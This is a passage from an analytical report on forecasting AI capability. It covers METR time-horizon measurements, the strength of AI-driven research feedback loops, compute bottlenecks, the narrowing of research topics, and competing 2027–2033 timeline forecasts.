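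Measurements of acceleration are also easy to get wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed for a random half of them. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the size of the effect is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

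A large speedup on some tasks can have a limited effect overall. Suppose that writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. The other half of the work remains the bottleneck until AI can speed that up too.

Deciding which ideas are worth trying may be a bottleneck. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' judgements 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, including some that solved famous mathematical problems that autumn. Two scored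 close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The test has its own weakness, because the experts judged the proposals rather than the results of carrying them out. If experts often misjudge which research will succeed, agreement with them is an imperfect measure of good taste. Poor judgement also matters less where experiments are easy to run. A system that can test 1,000 ideas automatically does not have to predict which one will work, provided its tests are reliable.

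Current systems also fail in more ordinary ways. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a comparison of systems that generate research ideas, asked one of them, The AI Scientist-v2, for 200 ideas and got 153. In 44 of the other 47 attempts, the system used all three of its allowed rounds to search the literature and never proposed an idea.

### How strong the feedback loop is

AI that improves AI research could lead to better AI, which could then improve the research further. Many people in the industry expect this loop to cause an explosive increase in capability, but the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that new ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI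 merely to avoid slowing down.

A simple model shows what such a weak loop would mean. Suppose each improvement leads to a second one that is a fraction *r* of its size, then a third that is *r* times the second, and so on. The total is

first improvement × 1/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. At 1 or above, the improvements never die away. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback makes the total only 11% to 25% larger than the first improvement.

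Naam accepts that this could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and good data is scarce. The loop could also strengthen once AI does all the work, because people would no longer limit its speed as they do in the coding example. Measurements taken before then could greatly understate the later effect. The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is undecided, and thinks the answer may make little practical difference because AI is improving so quickly anyway.

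AI research could replace growth in compute without causing an explosion, but it would have to make methods improve much faster. In the earlier example, compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, for a combined 15-fold gain. If compute stopped growing, methods would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast as now to match that gain (log 15/log 3). If efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year without more compute, as in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, they would have to improve six times as fast (log 15/log 1.57). Either rate would also have to last for years, even as the easier discoveries ran out.

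### Whether experiments need too much compute

Thousands of AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. The economic model of self-improvement described earlier shows how capability could level off in the extreme case where better methods always need more compute. A milder version of the problem is that the number of researchers grows while the compute for their experiments does not.

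The outcome depends on whether extra research effort can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on spending and staff at four leading AI companies. Two versions of their calculation gave opposite answers. In the first, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of compute. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, extra researchers hardly helped. Data from four companies over about a decade are too limited to show which version is right.

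Sutskever argues from past breakthroughs that research needs some compute, but not necessarily the largest computers in existence. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. AI researchers could also make better use of the available compute by writing faster code, stopping failed runs early and choosing experiments that give clearer answers.

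The examples are less reassuring than they seem. The transformer's inventors could see its usefulness in a small experiment, but Gundlach and colleagues warned that the next method whose benefits grow with scale may not stand out so early. Poor judgement makes the problem worse, because a laboratory that can afford only ten large experiments has to choose them well, and *TASTE* found that skill lacking.

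### Whether success narrows the search

Human researchers may also be exploring too few approaches. According to The Decoder, Sutskever complained that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" because every company did the same thing. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

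They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each paper's summary and measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention across all keywords. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. The coefficient barely changed for decades, even after the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, but began to rise in 2017, when the transformer was introduced.

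| Measure | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of attention across keywords | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Inequality of citations | 0.60 | slightly below a peak of 0.69 |
| AI's share of computer science papers | 40% | over 55% |
| Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0 to 5) | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Researchers made about 919,000 moves between the main areas of computer science over the whole period, and 54% of those moves were into AI. The researchers who moved were typically well established and mid-career.

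Lu and colleagues also tracked how ideas emerge and die out, treating each noun in a paper's summary as an idea. A noun counted as established if it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. New nouns became more common after each breakthrough, then less common. The number of active nouns rose towards a higher ceiling each time but later fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and sharply after the transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology, including after AlphaFold. They explain this by saying that new breakthroughs combine existing ideas, so a method that displaces its rivals leaves fewer ideas from which to develop the next one.

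They add that well-meant reforms could make this worse. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation of 100 scientists, this rule gave the five most prolific more influence over which papers got in, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers present it only as an illustration of what could happen.

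Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and that a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. Compute, investment and commercial demand all grew as the transformer spread, so the study cannot show that the transformer was the cause. It also misses unpublished work at companies, where much of the leading research now takes place. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since the first popular language models is too short for a firm conclusion.

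A larger share of attention for AI does not mean that fewer people are working on other things. The share of papers outside AI fell from 60% to 45%, but if the total number of papers grew by more than a third over those years, the number outside AI still increased. The history of neural networks also suggests that a successor may not need much attention at first. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before 2012, and a fairly small group of researchers kept studying them until there was enough data and compute to make them work.

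## What the evidence implies for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters most often use the time horizon, which has no maximum score, to turn findings about compute and methods into dates. These forecasts depend heavily on how fast the horizon grows and on whether that growth would continue if compute grew more slowly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's procedure has five steps:

1. People with relevant skills attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
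2. METR averages the times of those who succeeded at each task. If nobody succeeded, it estimates the time.
3. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in the place of the opponent:

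chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 8 hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task, a 50% chance on an 8-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore a quarter of its horizon at 50%. These hours are how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

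This curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

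Human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

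### The November 2026 update

According to METR's February 2026 progress report, the best models were becoming too capable for its tasks to measure well, since most of the tasks took people 8 hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast seemed much too conservative.

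METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Cotra's original guess turned out to be close, though it concerned the old tasks.

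Growth has clearly sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The exact current rate is less certain. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, not 3.6. The two endpoints also come from different sets of tasks.

Reinforcement learning works best on software tasks with checkable answers, so progress on them may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI found that the three measures on which AI progress had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's new tests also cover judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR staff judged none of the designs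 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon does not apply to those tasks.

### How much the dates depend on the rate

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a target is

months = doubling time × log2(target/27 hours)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000. The table counts from November 2026.

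| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 months (autumn 2027) | 19 months (summer 2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 45 months (summer 2030) |

These dates show how sensitive the result is to the rate and are not a forecast. The slower rate is close to the average from 2019 to 2025, so it is not a pessimistic extreme.

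Errors in the starting point matter less. If the 27-hour estimate of the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, every date in the faster column moves by about four months. Requiring higher reliability makes a larger difference. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, reaching the same target at 80% reliability takes two more doublings, which adds 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one.

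The later dates would also be hard to check, because timing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours of skilled work.

### How a compute slowdown enters a forecast

A trend line extends whatever caused past growth, including growth in compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute can slow down separately. The time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain in efficiency from better methods. The methods improve according to

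d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *E* is the compute used for experiments. The constant *λ* determines how much extra experiments help, and *β* how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Training and experiments are assumed to keep constant shares of total research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

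Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with much the same methods at several sizes. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude. But the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, most of the horizons were inferred from other tests, and two families are limited evidence for a general law.

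Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. The horizon at 50% reliability then reaches one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When the researchers allowed for the levelling off they had seen, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

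Adding human researchers to the model changed little, and halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. The model also rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more compute.

Progress since then has been faster than the model would suggest. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. The time horizon's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth a year, so under the model compute should also have grown about tenfold. OpenAI plans to triple its spending in 2026, which would increase its compute only about 4.5-fold even with chips improving about 1.5-fold. The comparison is loose, since that spending includes serving customers and other companies' models have also set time-horizon records. Still, something besides total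 compute probably sped up the trend. If it was the shift towards reinforcement learning, Toby Ord's argument about its rising cost suggests that the boost will fade, but if it was AI's help with research, the boost could last or grow.

### Three assumptions about methods

The effect of a slowdown depends mostly on what happens to methods. Suppose spending on compute stopped rising now, so that compute grew only as fast as chips improve, 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold. Suppose also that methods currently become three times as efficient each year, and that each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. Three assumptions then give very different results:

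| Assumption | Yearly efficiency gain from methods | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compute slowdown | 3 times | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| Methods improve independently of compute | 3 times | 6.5 months | 17 months | 40 months |
| Methods slow down in proportion to compute | 1.3 times | 14.5 months | 38 months | 90 months |
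| AI-run research doubles the rate of progress in methods | 9 times | 3.8 months | 10 months | 23 months |

The second row treats methods as a separate source of progress, as the standard formula for effective compute does. The third row follows Whitfill and colleagues. In the last row, methods make two years of progress in one, so the yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9, which almost cancels the slowdown.

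The evidence on past innovations fits something between the second and third rows, because some methods helped equally at every scale and others helped more at large scale. We can infer little from it about the last row, since AI systems did hardly any of that research. That row also assumes that AI researchers would not need the extra compute for experiments that human researchers have relied on.

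### Forecasts of very fast progress

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast sharply on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

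Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

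| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speedup that comes with each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
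| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use METR's estimate or information from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

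METR's published chart tracks Anthropic's models on an index that combines many tests. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggested that the data fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On this alternative reading, part of the apparent acceleration came from training a larger model, which matters for the argument about brute force. The suggestion is tentative because dprkay had to guess which family an unnamed model belonged to.

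A small randomised trial gives more direct evidence that newer models help with research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. But the trial covered only one task with a measurable result, and a 1.8-fold speedup on such tasks would accelerate research as a whole by less.

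The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. Its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's middle estimate was mid-2028 for an earlier milestone, an AI that could replace software engineers. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of seeing by November the speedup that METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong, which is a reason for caution about both the old and new dates.

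### The case for slower progress

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam makes the most detailed current case that these forecasts overstate the pace of progress. Naam compares time horizons based on METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the test-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, Naam's extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

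Part of the larger gap comes from the extrapolation. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours in November would correspond to about 7 hours at 80% reliability, still more than 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Impossible tasks could explain some of the rest, an objection Naam also addresses. Suppose 15% of the requests in real work are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). On the curve used earlier, with *b* equal to 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but 94% of the time only on tasks a sixteenth as long. The measured 80% horizon would then be a quarter of its true length, which is a large error but smaller than a factor of 30.

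Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, while a request at work often depends on unstated preferences and knowledge of earlier projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

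An assistant that reliably completes only 12-minute tasks could still save researchers a great deal of time if it completes hundreds of them a day. Naam's data are therefore better evidence against the idea that AI can already run long projects alone than against METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic.

### Where the forecasts disagree

The forecasts for 2027 depend little on a limit to compute. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher that year, and Whitfill and colleagues project that growth in compute will slow only from about 2028, so both could be right. A compute limit matters more if the 2027 forecast fails, because AI would then have to keep improving while compute grows more slowly.

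Those two forecasts differ mainly on how methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues hold that better methods come from more experiments, so a shortage of compute slows progress on methods. Lifland and colleagues expect AI researchers to speed up the search for methods, and to speed it up further as they improve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That evidence is relevant, but Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly at the time, so a shortage would not yet have appeared.

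Naam's disagreement with both is largely about measurement. If test results greatly overstate what AI can do at work, a forecast can predict the next test score correctly and still be wrong about when AI will replace researchers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project had already seen part of this problem. They explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so they turned to company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. These measures are closer to real work, but employees' estimates of their own speedup have been badly wrong before.

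### What a capability trend leaves open

None of these trends alone can show that brute force is still working, because developers changed their methods while increasing compute. The results from Llama and Qwen show that many explanations can fit the same trend. With methods fixed, the horizon grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454. At that rate, the horizon's 3.3-fold annual growth up to 2025 would require effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. That fits fourfold annual growth in training compute combined with a 3.5-fold annual gain from methods, which is what Whitfill and colleagues estimated.

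By the same formula, tenfold growth in the horizon in a year would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold. If training compute grew fivefold, everything else would have had to improve 32-fold. Methods may have suddenly become much better, or developers may have used far more compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which would be brute force in another form. Or the exponent of 0.454 may no longer apply, because it comes from older models that were not trained to reason at length.

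A slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would lengthen the doubling time considerably if most of the recent gain came from compute, but much less if most of it came from methods that work at any scale. Until then, the two explanations predict nearly the same trend, so forecasters can extend it without knowing which is right, as long as the mix of compute and methods stays the same.
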